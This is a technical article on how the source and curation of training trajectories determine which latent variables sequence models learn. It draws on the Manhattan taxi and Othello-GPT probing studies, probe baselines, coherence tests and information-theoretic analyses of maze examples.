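# How the distribution of training trajectories determines which latent variables a model learns

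## Trajectories, policies and hidden variables

Many machine-learning models learn from records of what somebody did, such as the moves of old games or the words of a web page. These records leave out most of the circumstances behind each choice. The score of a chess game, for example, lists the moves but not the board positions, so a model may have to reconstruct the position to continue the score well. A latent variable is a quantity, like this position, that shapes the data without appearing in it.

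How do the latent variables a model learns depend on the skill of the producer of its training trajectories, the range of that producer's behavior and how the trajectories were later selected? Does the model learn the variables that matter for reaching a goal, or only those that help it imitate the producer?

### A log of taxi directions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a log of taxi rides in Manhattan. For each ride, the log lists the starting point, the destination and the compass direction the driver took at each intersection (north, north-west, east and so on), followed by an end marker. It contains no map or street names, and it never states the taxi's location after the starting point. The city's taxi commission had released only the pickup and drop-off coordinates of real rides, so the researchers wrote programs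 that filled in the turns on a street graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from the information it has. In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent has an internal state *z*, and its policy π picks the action *a* = π(*z*). The environment then returns an observation, which the agent uses to update *z* before choosing again. A policy can also be random, in which case π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*. For the taxi, an action is a compass direction, and "take the shortest route" and "turn at random" are both policies.

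A trajectory is a recorded sequence of actions, sometimes with the accompanying observations and rewards (numbers that score how well each step served the task). Definitions vary. In *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), each step comprises the state, action, reward and next state, while *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) includes only states and actions. The taxi log contains even less, with only actions after the first two entries. The difference matters here because a recorded state is no longer latent.

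The behavior policy is the rule, person or program whose choices produced the trajectories. For Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues used three programs. One always took the shortest path, another computed shortest paths after randomly altering the lengths of the streets, roughly as traffic might, and the third took random walks. The streets were the same each time, but the trajectories differed in which streets they ran along and how often. A model that learns from these trajectories has no other information about Manhattan.

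### What the model has to predict

In next-token prediction, the method used in the first stage of training large language models, a record is a string of symbols called tokens. The model takes the string so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that followed. Whoever wrote the string chose its tokens, and the model only predicts them. In the taxi log, the next token is always an action or the end marker. In a log that alternated the driver's turns with what the driver saw through the windshield, it would sometimes be an observation.

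Imitation learning starts from a collection of trajectories by an expert, often a human, and aims at a policy that performs the task well. No rewards come with the data. The simplest version, behavior cloning, treats the expert's action in each state as the right answer and minimizes

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(*a* | *s*),

where the sum runs over the N recorded pairs of state and action and θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the model. The model predicts the next action, then. On the taxi log this is the same calculation as next-token prediction, with the history of turns in place of the state. The two part company in use: an imitator has to act. Belkhale and colleagues describe how a small error in one action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, which invites a larger error, until the policy is somewhere the expert never went and the data offer no guidance.

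Reinforcement learning adds a reward and seeks a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards over a trajectory, whether or not anyone has ever behaved that way. In online reinforcement learning, the learner's own policy produces the data, so the data change as the policy improves. Many methods estimate a value function, which is the expected total reward from a given state onward. Model-based methods also learn to predict the next observation and reward. Other methods adjust the policy directly.

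Reinforcement learning can also be done offline, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines as learning from previously collected data without collecting any more. A behavior policy, which need not be an expert, produces the data once. The difficulty, Murphy explains, is that nobody can find out what would have happened after an action the behavior policy did not take. Some offline methods resemble imitation. The decision transformer, for example, predicts the next recorded action, but one of its inputs is the remaining reward, so a user can later ask for actions associated with a high reward.

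These differences in target affect which facts are worth representing. A fact about the world helps predict a driver's next turn only if it influences the driver, but it can help predict the next observation even when every driver ignores it.

### Three kinds of latent variable

The most familiar kind of latent variable is the state of the world. In the Manhattan log, the state is the current intersection and the destination, with about 21 million possible combinations. Reinforcement-learning theory often assumes that observations reveal the state completely, in which case none of it is latent. The taxi log, by contrast, contains no observations after the ride begins. Anyone with a street map could still start at the pickup point, follow the turns and work out exactly where the taxi is. The position is latent because the model has no map and can only build up something like one from many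 rides.

A task often requires knowing only part of the state. A goal-relevant variable is a feature of the world that one must know to choose well for a given goal, so which variables are relevant depends on the goal. To make one legal turn, a driver needs to know which exits the current intersection has. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined the Manhattan models and sorted some 4,500 intersections by their legal moves, which gave only 104 groups. To reach a distant address, the driver also needs to know which direction it is in.

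A model can have a usable encoding of the direction to a destination but only a poor one of its current position. In the model trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could read off the taxi's position correctly at least nine times in ten at only 12.7 percent of intersections. Yet when they altered the same model's internal encoding of the direction to the destination, the taxi's course followed the new direction to within about 26 degrees. The next section explains how such readings and alterations work and how much they prove.

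Source variables are properties of whoever produced the data, such as skill, identity or reliability. If the three Manhattan logs were shuffled together, it would be fairly clear after a few turns whether a ride was heading for its destination or wandering. Knowing this would improve predictions of the next turn, even though it is a fact about the program that produced the ride, not about Manhattan. Text has many such variables. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a training corpus as the work of many agents. Each author, drawn from a population, has certain beliefs and desires, forms an intention that fits them, and writes text based on that intention. The paper argues that a language model can learn to encode these hidden variables without being told to, much as it learns grammar. It also concedes that real authors have messier mental states than beliefs and desires.

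The random-walk model has something like a source variable, even though all its training routes came from a single program. Beckmann and colleagues found a direction in its activations that works like a dial between extreme wandering and nearly shortest paths.

The three kinds can overlap. For someone deciding whether to believe a witness, the witness's reliability is both a source variable and the variable that matters most to the goal.

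### Quality, coverage, curation and size

Belkhale and colleagues complain that the imitation-learning literature uses "data quality" interchangeably for the expert's proficiency and the breadth of states in the data. They propose calling a dataset good to the extent that the policy learned from it visits the same states as the expert. This is a sensible measure of outcome, but it depends on the learning algorithm as well as the data, so it does not describe the data alone.

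Four properties need separate names. Policy quality is how well the behavior policy achieves the task's goal. Coverage is the share of possible states and actions that the trajectories visit. Curation means choosing, filtering or reweighting existing records. *Geometric Entropy* (2026), a paper on robot demonstrations, lists several such methods, including filters for suboptimal data. Belkhale and colleagues also use "curation" for coaching the demonstrator, which changes the behavior policy itself. Size is the number of records.

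*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* measures two properties of a dataset, quality and coverage. It measures quality as the average return of the trajectories, where the return is the sum of rewards, rescaled so that different tasks are comparable. It measures coverage as the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset, divided by the number in a reference dataset of equal size. If the sizes differed, a larger dataset would tend to score higher on coverage merely for being larger.

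A toy example shows that the four properties can vary separately. A town has nine intersections in a three-by-three grid, with two-way streets between neighbors, which gives 24 possible pairs of intersection and direction. A taxi starts at the station in the south-west corner and should reach the hospital in the north-east corner. Every ride lasts exactly four moves, the minimum needed to reach the hospital.

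| Log | Rides (E = east, N = north, W = west, S = south) | Size | Rides that arrive | Pairs visited | Selection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | EENN twice, NNEE twice | 4 | all | 8 | none |
| Larger | EENN four times, NNEE four times | 8 | all | 8 | none |
| Broader | EENN, NNEE, ENEN, NENE | 4 | all | 12 | none |
| Less skilled | NESW twice, ENWS twice | 4 | none | 8 | none |
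| Curated | EENN three times, NNEE once | 4 | all | 8 | yes |

The larger log repeats what the baseline already contains. The broader log includes rides through the central intersection, which every baseline ride goes around, so nobody could tell from the baseline alone that the center of town exists. The less skilled driver circles the first block and ends up back at the station, but visits as many pairs as the baseline driver. For the curated log, the baseline driver made eight rides, four by each route, and a dispatcher kept three that start east and one by the other route. This log matches the baseline in size, arrivals and coverage, but because of the dispatcher's selection, a model that learns from it will give "east" a probability of three quarters as the first move instead of one half.

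Real dispatchers are more likely to keep records of successful rides than of failed ones. If a driver reaches the destination one time in three and someone deletes the failed rides, every ride left in the log is a success. The log's average return then measures the surviving records rather than the policy that produced them.

A count of pairs also does not show where they are. The less skilled driver's eight pairs are all around the first block, and none is next to the hospital. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) makes the same point about fully random behavior policies, which try every action but only in the states they happen to reach. According to *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of scheduling problems, even quality and coverage together do not establish whether the data are dense enough around the states a good policy would use.

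Which property matters most depends on the learner. Across 6,750 training runs in six simulated environments, *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that behavior cloning competed with the best offline methods when the trajectories had high returns. Deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each action and don't have to stay close to the data, needed high coverage. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) reports that deep Q-networks needed some coverage even when the data were rich in reward, whereas conservative Q-learning, a more pessimistic variant, did not. In the scheduling study, coverage mattered more than quality, which the paper attributes to the task having trajectories of equal length and rewards that arrive at every step and match the objective exactly. All these experiments measured only how well the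 learned policy performed, which is at best indirect evidence of which variables it represented.

Outside toy examples, the four properties seldom change one at a time. The Manhattan logs differ by design in policy quality and coverage, but they also differ in size, with 2.9 million rides for shortest paths, 31 million for noisy paths and 91 million for random walks. Beckmann and colleagues could read off 12.7 percent of intersections in the shortest-path model, 17.1 percent in the noisy-path model and 99.6 percent in the random-walk model, and they call data the most important lever. Size alone probably doesn't explain the jump to 99.6 percent. The noisy-path model had more than ten times as many rides as the shortest-path model and a much larger network, but scored only about four percentage points higher. The random-walk model had only three times as many rides as the noisy-path model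 and a network with the same dimensions. But the random walker is also far worse than the other two programs at reaching an address efficiently, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of broad coverage from that of low policy quality.

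## When a model counts as representing a variable

Beckmann and colleagues tested the Manhattan models by reading and by altering their activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. A model can pass one test and fail the other, so whether some training data taught a model a variable depends on what counts as representing it.

Researchers use three standards, given here from weakest to strongest. A variable is decodable if a probe, a small trained classifier, can predict it from the model's activations. The model uses it causally if changing its encoding in the activations changes the output as a change in the variable itself would. The outputs are coherent with respect to it if the model allows the same continuations after any two histories that lead to the same state, and different continuations after histories that lead to different states.

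### Othello-GPT

The usual test case is the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with two black and two white discs in the center. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own color, and the trapped discs then change color. A transcript lists only the squares where players placed discs, so the colors on the board are latent. One move can change the colors of several discs, including some that aren't next to the new one.

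In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, to predict the next move in such transcripts. Their main model, Othello-GPT, learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of its eight layers produces 512 numbers for every move so far. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board. Each of the 60 playable squares is just a symbol in its input, and the symbols themselves don't show that C4 is next to B4.

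Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01 percent of cases, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorized games cannot explain this. The researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, a quarter of the game tree. A model trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent. A later section compares Othello-GPT with a model they trained on championship games.

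### Reading the board with a probe

For each square, a linear probe multiplies the 512 activations *x* by a table of weights *W*. This gives one score each for black, white and empty, which the probe turns into probabilities:

p = softmax(*Wx*).

Training the probe adjusts only *W* and leaves the Othello model as it was. A nonlinear probe adds a small layer in between,

p = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)),

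where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The extra layer allows the probe to respond to combinations of activations that no weighted sum can pick out.

Li and colleagues' linear probes misclassified at least 20 percent of squares at every layer, hardly better than the error rate of about 27 percent for probes on an untrained network. The nonlinear probes' error rate fell as low as 1.7 percent on the trained network but stayed above 25 percent on the untrained one. At the time, this looked like evidence that the board representation was essentially nonlinear.

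Another possibility was that the probe computed the board and the model did not, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists as a caution. The list of moves determines the board completely, so a powerful enough probe could recover the moves from the activations and play through the game itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the general point for language. Under a mild assumption, a model's internal representation of a sentence holds exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence does. The paper concludes that one should always use the best probe available, without artificial limits. That is reasonable for measuring information. But learning what training has done requires testing whether the variable is in a form that later layers can easily pick up, and limiting the probe is a rough way to do this.

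Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of how the researchers had coded the board. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both sides, so a disc's color is relevant to its predictions only relative to whose turn it is. Black discs are the current player's own on Black's turn and the opponent's on White's. Linear probes trained on the same network reached 99.6 percent accuracy when they classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", but only about 75 percent when they used "black", "white" and "empty".

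The coding can determine whether a linear probe works. Let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when *mt* = 1. Suppose the activations contain *m* and *t* but not their product. A linear probe for black needs a score *am* + *bt* + *c* that is positive when *m* and *t* are equal and negative when they differ. The scores for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2*c*, so 2*c* must be positive. The scores for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) also add up to 2*c*, so it must be negative too, which is a contradiction. No such linear probe exists, although a nonlinear probe can easily compute the product.

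Later papers found similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies layer by layer, from 90.8 to 99.5 percent, and finds that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer model. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained new models and could again use linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty".

If a probe fails to find a variable in a model trained on some set of trajectories, the model may not have learned the variable from that data, or it may represent the variable in a form the probe didn't test for.

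### How high a probe score has to be

Positive results need care too, because part of the board is easy to guess. In October 2026, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposed reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the accuracy that a classifier can reach from simple features of the input, without the model. The ceiling is the accuracy that the full input permits, and the distance between them is the headroom. The share of headroom that a probe recovers is then

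(probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg computed three floors, each from more information than the last. The move number and the location of the square give an accuracy of about 0.62. Adding details of the last few moves raises it to 0.66. The strictest floor, about 0.80, also uses who placed a disc on the square and how long ago. This is equivalent to knowing how the board would look if discs never changed color, so the gap between this floor and the ceiling is due entirely to flips.

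| Coding of the board | Strictest floor | Linear probe | Headroom recovered | Nonlinear probe | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white / empty | 0.80 | 0.745 | none (below the floor) | 0.89 | 45% |
| Mine / theirs / empty | 0.81 | 0.986 | 92% | 0.985 | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white did worse than a classifier that had no access to the model and ignored flips. That floor came from a nonlinear classifier, but a linear one still reached 0.762. Adding the activations to a linear probe on the placement features did not improve accuracy in the black/white coding, but raised it by 18 percentage points in the mine/theirs coding. That gain is good evidence that the network computes flips, though the 92 percent figure depends on the choice of floor. As Garg notes, simple features that roughly approximated the flips would raise the floor and lower that figure.

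Floors and ceilings also depend on the data, which matters when comparing models with different training sets. In another experiment, Garg trained transformers to estimate an effect by pooling several simulated studies, some noisier than others. On test data dominated by sampling noise, a probe for the total precision of the studies explained 40 percent of the variance, down from 64 percent. The ceiling had also fallen, from 82 to 47 percent, because the noisier data contained less information. The probe recovered about the same share of the gap between floor and ceiling as before (78 percent, then 82), so its lower score was not evidence of a worse representation. The same problem could arise if one Othello model were probed on expert games and another on random games. A fair comparison needs the same test positions for both models, or at least a separate floor and ceiling for each set.

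A probe shows only that information about a variable is present in a model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B distinguished two kinds of task with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers. That accuracy doesn't show where the model uses the distinction, or whether it uses it at all. Interventions, by contrast, had their largest effect at layer 5.

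### Changing the board inside the model

To test for causal use, researchers edit the activations and see what happens to the output. Li and colleagues took a partly played game and chose one disc to change, for instance the one on E6 from white to black. They then adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe reported the altered board:

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*.

Here *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α is the step size. One edit in the middle of the network is not enough, because later layers also use activations that the edit did not change. So the researchers repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting point onward.

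If the altered board allows *N* legal moves, one can count the illegal moves among the model's *N* most probable moves and the legal moves missing from them. Li and colleagues found an average of 0.12 such errors after the edit, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. The unreachable boards are a more convincing test because the training games contain no examples of them to copy.

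The mine/yours coding made the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left 0.02 errors.

An intervention is stronger evidence that a model represents a variable when the edit is simple. A common way to test whether a network implements an algorithm is to match parts of its activations to the algorithm's variables, swap those parts between two inputs, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. It also reports a perfect score on this kind of test for language models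 with random weights, using a sentence-completion task. Without a limit on the matching's complexity, a successful intervention may therefore be due entirely to the matching rather than to anything the network learned in training. This is unlikely when the edit only adds a single fixed vector.

Decodable variables can fail the causal test. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into thousands of components and ranked these twice, by how much they contributed to the probe's prediction and by how strongly they affected the model's answer of "True" or "False". The two rankings had little in common. Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending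 on how many were removed. Removing components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. When the researchers chose the components on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed but remained, at 12 percent against 8.5 percent. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, found a starker case in chess. In most of their models, the decodable board state had no causal role in the next move.

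A model can also make causal use of a variable without relying on it exclusively. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of an Othello game, the network often determines the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board becomes readable, and that this happens more often as the game goes on. Perhaps, with few empty squares left, a shortcut that ignores most of the board is good enough. Yet edits to the board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

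Whether a model uses a variable also depends on the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarizes the philosopher Harding's view that a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses that information to perform a particular task, and objects that this makes claims about representation less general. The restriction seems right for studying the effects of training data. The Othello edits show that training on random games made the network rely on the board to find legal moves, but not whether it would also rely on the board to choose good ones. If an edit fails, the cause may be the training data or the edit itself.

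### Compression and distinction

Editing one position at a time does not show that a model's outputs are consistent over a whole game. Chawla and colleagues call an internal representation a world model if the latent state can be reconstructed from it, but this definition does not require the outputs to respect that state. Counting illegal moves is one way to check, but the result depends on the counting method. Othello-GPT's top prediction is almost never illegal, but Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rose during the game and reached 7.1 percent at move 58.

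Vafa and colleagues use a game called cumulative Connect-4 to show that counting a model's legal predictions can be badly misleading. Players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds *n* discs, until the board is full. Four in a row has no effect. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if its column has room. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, but all its predictions are legal until a column fills up.

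Each column can hold from 0 to *n* discs, so the share of states with no full column is (*n*/(*n* + 1))⁷. For *n* = 1,000 this is about 99.3 percent, so the empty model predicts legal moves more than 99 percent of the time. With six rows, as in ordinary Connect-4, the share would be only 34 percent, though the model would represent just as little about the board.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has completely recovered the rules if it allows exactly the legal moves after every possible history. A model that is nearly right about single moves, however, may not have nearly recovered the rules. For example, suppose a game has seven columns that each hold up to 1,000 discs. Column 1 holds 997 discs in position P and 998 in position Q, and the other columns are empty. All seven moves are legal in both positions, but the sequences 1, 1, 1 and 1, 4, 1, 1 are legal only from P, because the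 third disc in column 1 doesn't fit in Q. The boundary between P and Q consists of sequences like these, which are legal from P and illegal from Q only because of their last move. A model's boundary is defined in the same way, by comparing the sequences it accepts after two histories. The model accepts a sequence if it gives every move in it a probability above some threshold, which Vafa and colleagues set at 1 percent.

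The compression test checks whether the model treats equal states as equal:

1. Pick a state at random, and two different histories that lead to it.
2. Look for continuations that the model accepts after one history and rejects after the other.
3. Score the pair 1 if there are none and 0 if there are any, since every such difference is a mistake.
4. Average over many pairs and states. The result is the compression precision.

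The distinction test checks whether it treats different states as different:

1. Pick two different states, and a history that leads to each.
2. Work out the true boundary between the states, and the model's boundary between the histories.
3. Calculate the recall, which is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.
4. Calculate the precision, which is the share of the model's boundary that really is legal from the first state and illegal from the second, and average both scores over many pairs.

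The empty Connect-4 model accepts any move after any history. Because it never treats two histories differently, its distinction recall is 0 for every pair of states, but its compression precision is a perfect 1. A model that treated every history as a separate state would have the opposite problem. The Manhattan model trained on random walks tended to do this, and a later section gives its scores.

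Both tests use only the model's outputs, so an overpowered probe cannot distort their results, but they don't identify which variable a model lacks. They require a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, and the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, which is Balogh and Jelasity's main objection. They instead have an adversary play chess against the model, choosing legal moves that make an illegal reply likely. A model is sound if it always answers a legal history with a legal move, so one illegal reply proves that it is not sound. None of their models was sound. But soundness is a weaker requirement than coherence. For example, a sound player of cumulative Connect-4 would only need to track one column that still has room.

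The tests have a more serious problem when they compare models trained on different data. As Balogh and Jelasity point out, a model trained to predict the next move of strong players cannot distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, because both are missing from the data. Similarly, a perfect predictor of shortest-path taxi rides would give almost no probability to a legal turn away from the destination. The distinction test would count that turn as rejected, lowering recall even though the model had learned the distribution of rides exactly. Random Othello games avoid this problem because every legal move has a probability of at least one in sixty, well above the threshold.

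The compression test is fairer to models trained on skilled sources, as long as the source's choices depend only on the current state. In a log that mixed shortest-path rides with random walks, the choices would also depend on the type of ride. If two taxis were at the same intersection with the same destination, but one had come directly and the other had wandered, a good predictor would rule out some turns for the first that it would allow for the second. The compression test would count this difference as an error, but would pass a model that ignored the taxis' earlier routes.

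## Which variables the training data make necessary

A model that perfectly predicts shortest-path taxi rides rules out many legal turns without increasing its training loss. The facts a model must represent to predict its data well can therefore differ from the facts about the city. One can calculate exactly how much ignoring a variable increases the loss that most sequence models minimize, and the increase depends on who produced the trajectories.

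### What it costs to ignore a variable

Let *Y* be the thing to predict, such as the next action, and let *X* and *Z* be two pieces of information about the history. Next-token prediction and behavior cloning both minimize the average log loss, which is −log *q* when the model gave probability *q* to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and the lowest possible average loss for predicting a fair coin toss is one bit.

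If a model knows only *X* and predicts *Y* with probabilities *q*(*Y* | *X*), its expected loss is

E[−log *q*(*Y* | *X*)] = H(*Y* | *X*) + E[KL(*p*(· | *X*) ‖ *q*(· | *X*))].

Here *p* is the distribution of the training data, and H(*Y* | *X*), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains for someone who knows *X*. The last term measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero for a perfect model, so H(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest possible loss without *Z*. With *Z*, the lowest possible loss is H(*Y* | *X*, *Z*). Ignoring *Z* therefore costs

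H(*Y* | *X*) − H(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) = I(*Y*; *Z* | *X*),

which is the conditional mutual information between *Y* and *Z* given *X*. In words, it is how much *Z* would still help to predict *Y* for someone who already knows *X*.

Ignoring *Z* does not make predictions of *Y* worse if *Z* has no connection with *Y*, or if *X* already contains everything about *Y* that *Z* would add. Either condition can hold under one behavior policy and fail under another, because *p* depends partly on the policy. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the environment's responses and the policy's choices, so a new driver in the same city can change how much each variable helps to predict *Y*.

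*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) gives a reason for measuring the benefit of extra information with the logarithm. It allows any loss function and defines the benefit as the drop in the lowest achievable loss. Its one condition is that processing the target must not increase the benefit, provided the processing keeps everything the extra information bears on. If the target has at least three possible values, the benefit must then be the mutual information, up to a constant factor, or the conditional mutual information for a predictor that already has some information. When the target has only two values, other measures also satisfy the condition.

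The increase in loss from ignoring a variable is averaged over the training data, so it is small for a variable that is crucial only in a very rare situation. If the increase is zero, a model can reach the same loss without representing the variable, but it may represent it anyway. The next section looks at what happens when two variables predict equally well.

### When a policy makes a cue redundant

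Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) worked out in *Bad Habits* how a policy changes which variables a learner needs. Their main example is a small grid called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent starts at the left end, where it sees a green or purple signal. The right end has a green goal and a purple goal. The agent gets a reward of +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for each step. It always observes its location. It sees the signal only at the start, but it can remember past observations.

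The agent doesn't always have to remember the signal all the way to the goals. Suppose it has learned to move up after a green signal and down after a purple one, and then to take the shortest path. The two paths don't overlap, so from the first step onward the agent's location shows which signal it saw. As long as it keeps to these paths, it can forget the signal and still reach the right goal every time. However, the maze has other optimal paths, and if the two in use shared a cell, the agent's location there would not show which signal it saw.

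Suau and colleagues describe a state *s* by a list of variables, which in this maze is the whole history of locations, signals and actions. A representation Φ keeps some of these variables and drops the others. It is Markov if what it keeps is enough to predict the reward and its own next value:

R(*s*, *a*) = R(Φ(*s*), *a*) and Pr(Φ(*s*′) | *s*, *a*) = Pr(Φ(*s*′) | Φ(*s*), *a*).

They then relax this definition so that it applies to a single policy π.

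| Representation | Where the two conditions must hold | Example in the T-Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | In every state, for every action | Signal, location and previous action |
| Minimal | As for Markov, with no variable to spare | Signal and location |
| π-Markov | In the states π visits, for the actions it takes there | Location and previous action, if π is optimal |
| π-minimal | As for π-Markov, with no variable to spare | Location alone, if π is optimal |

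The last two rows apply only after the first step, since the agent needs the signal at the start. If the agent never moves, the π-minimal representation is empty, because the reward and the location never change.

A policy confounds a representation if observing the variables it keeps and setting them by hand lead to different predictions. Formally, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(*s*), *a*) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(*s*)), *a*),

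or the same inequality holds for the probabilities of the next representation. The left side is the reward in the states that fit the description and that π visits. The do-operator on the right comes from the theory of causal inference. It stands for an intervention that sets the variables in Φ(*s*) to their values and leaves the rest open, so the right side covers every state that fits, including those π never visits. Take the description "at the green goal". Under the optimal policy, the reward there is always +1. An agent that someone simply placed there would get +1 or −1, depending on a signal that the description omits.

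Theorem 1 in the paper states that if a π-Markov representation contains only some of the variables in a minimal representation, then the policy π confounds it. The proof is by contradiction. Without confounding, the representation's predictions would hold in every state that fits its description, visited or not, so it would be Markov without any restriction to π. That is impossible, because by definition removing any variable from a minimal representation breaks the Markov property. A representation can therefore leave out these variables only by relying on a correlation that the policy created. A follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), calls Markov representations "causal state representations" because they hold under any policy.

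The effect does not require memory. In another maze, Diversion, the agent always sees its row and column. The optimal path stays in the top row, so the agent can ignore its row. A later section covers the training runs in which Suau and colleagues tested whether agents actually ignore such variables.

Policies can also bring irrelevant variables into a representation (Proposition 2). In the paper's example, an agent in a grid observes its location and a clock. Time has no effect on the rewards or on where a move leads, so a minimal representation leaves it out. But if the agent always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, the clock determines the location, and the clock alone is a π-minimal representation. The clock is still not strictly necessary, because the location alone would work just as well, and given either one, the other adds 0 bits.

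Imitation can make a variable strictly necessary even if it is irrelevant to the reward. Suppose a walker turned upward on even-numbered days and downward on odd ones. The date would not affect the reward, but it would give a model predicting the walker's turns a full bit of information.

### The maze in numbers

In a simplified version of the maze, we can calculate the value of the cue exactly. The cue is green or purple with equal probability. The walker then takes an upper or a lower lane to a junction, where it turns up to the green goal or down to the purple one. The walker can reach either goal from either lane. The reward is +1 for the goal that matches the cue and −1 for the other.

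One model predicts the turn at the junction and knows which lane the walker is in. Another predicts the reward at the goal and knows which goal the walker reached. How many bits does each gain from also knowing the cue? Some answers involve the entropy of an event with probability *q*,

H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

| Source of the trajectories | Value of the cue for the next action | Value of the cue for the reward |
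|---|---|---|
| Walker who chooses lane and turn at random | 0 | 1 |
| The same walker, after someone deletes the failed episodes | 1 | 0 |
| Expert who never leaves its path | 0 | 0 |
| Expert whom something pushes into the wrong lane in a fraction *q* of episodes | H(*q*) | 0 |
| Creature of habit who turns according to the lane, with the same pushes | 0 | H(*q*) |

The random walker ignores the cue, so the cue doesn't help predict its turns. But the cue determines whether the walker reached the right goal, and without it the reward can't be predicted better than chance. For the expert that never leaves its path, the lane already reveals the cue and the reward is always +1, so the cue doesn't help predict its turns or its reward.

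The fourth row differs because the expert recovers from its pushes. It still turns toward the correct goal, so the lane predicts the turn correctly in only a fraction 1 − *q* of episodes. The cue removes the remaining uncertainty, which is 0.081 bits if the push happens in 1% of episodes and 0.469 bits if it happens in 10%. The expert's reward is still always +1. The creature of habit does not recover, so its turns still follow from the lane, but its rewards now depend on whether the lane matched the cue.

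Deleting the failed episodes reverses both entries for the random walker. Every turn in the remaining episodes matches the cue, even though the walker ignored it. A model trained on these episodes needs the cue to predict the next action, just as it would if they came from an expert who wandered between the lanes on the way.

All five rows have the same maze and rewards, and in each of them an agent needs to know the cue to get the reward reliably. Whether a model needs the cue, however, depends on the combination of behavior and target. Neither policy quality nor coverage alone determines this. The two experts succeed equally often, but only the one who has to recover produces actions that can't be predicted from the lane. The random walker and the expert with pushes both visit the wrong lane, but only the expert's actions there give information about the cue.

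The choice of target also limits how far the results of Suau and colleagues apply to imitation. They prove that if one policy takes only actions that another policy might also take, then predicting rewards and transitions under the narrower policy never requires more variables than under the broader one, at least in states that both visit. The result doesn't hold for predicting actions, because an expert who recovers takes only a few of the actions open to a random walker, yet the cue is needed to predict the expert's turns and not the random walker's.

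When recoveries are rare, the cue reduces the training loss very little. With eight predictions per episode and a push in one episode out of a hundred, the reduction is about 0.01 bits per prediction. It also depends on what other information the model has. If the input included the expert's lane before the push, the model could infer the cue from the lane, and the cue itself would again add nothing. The data make one bit of information necessary, and the model can get that bit from any part of the record that contains it.

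### Predictive states

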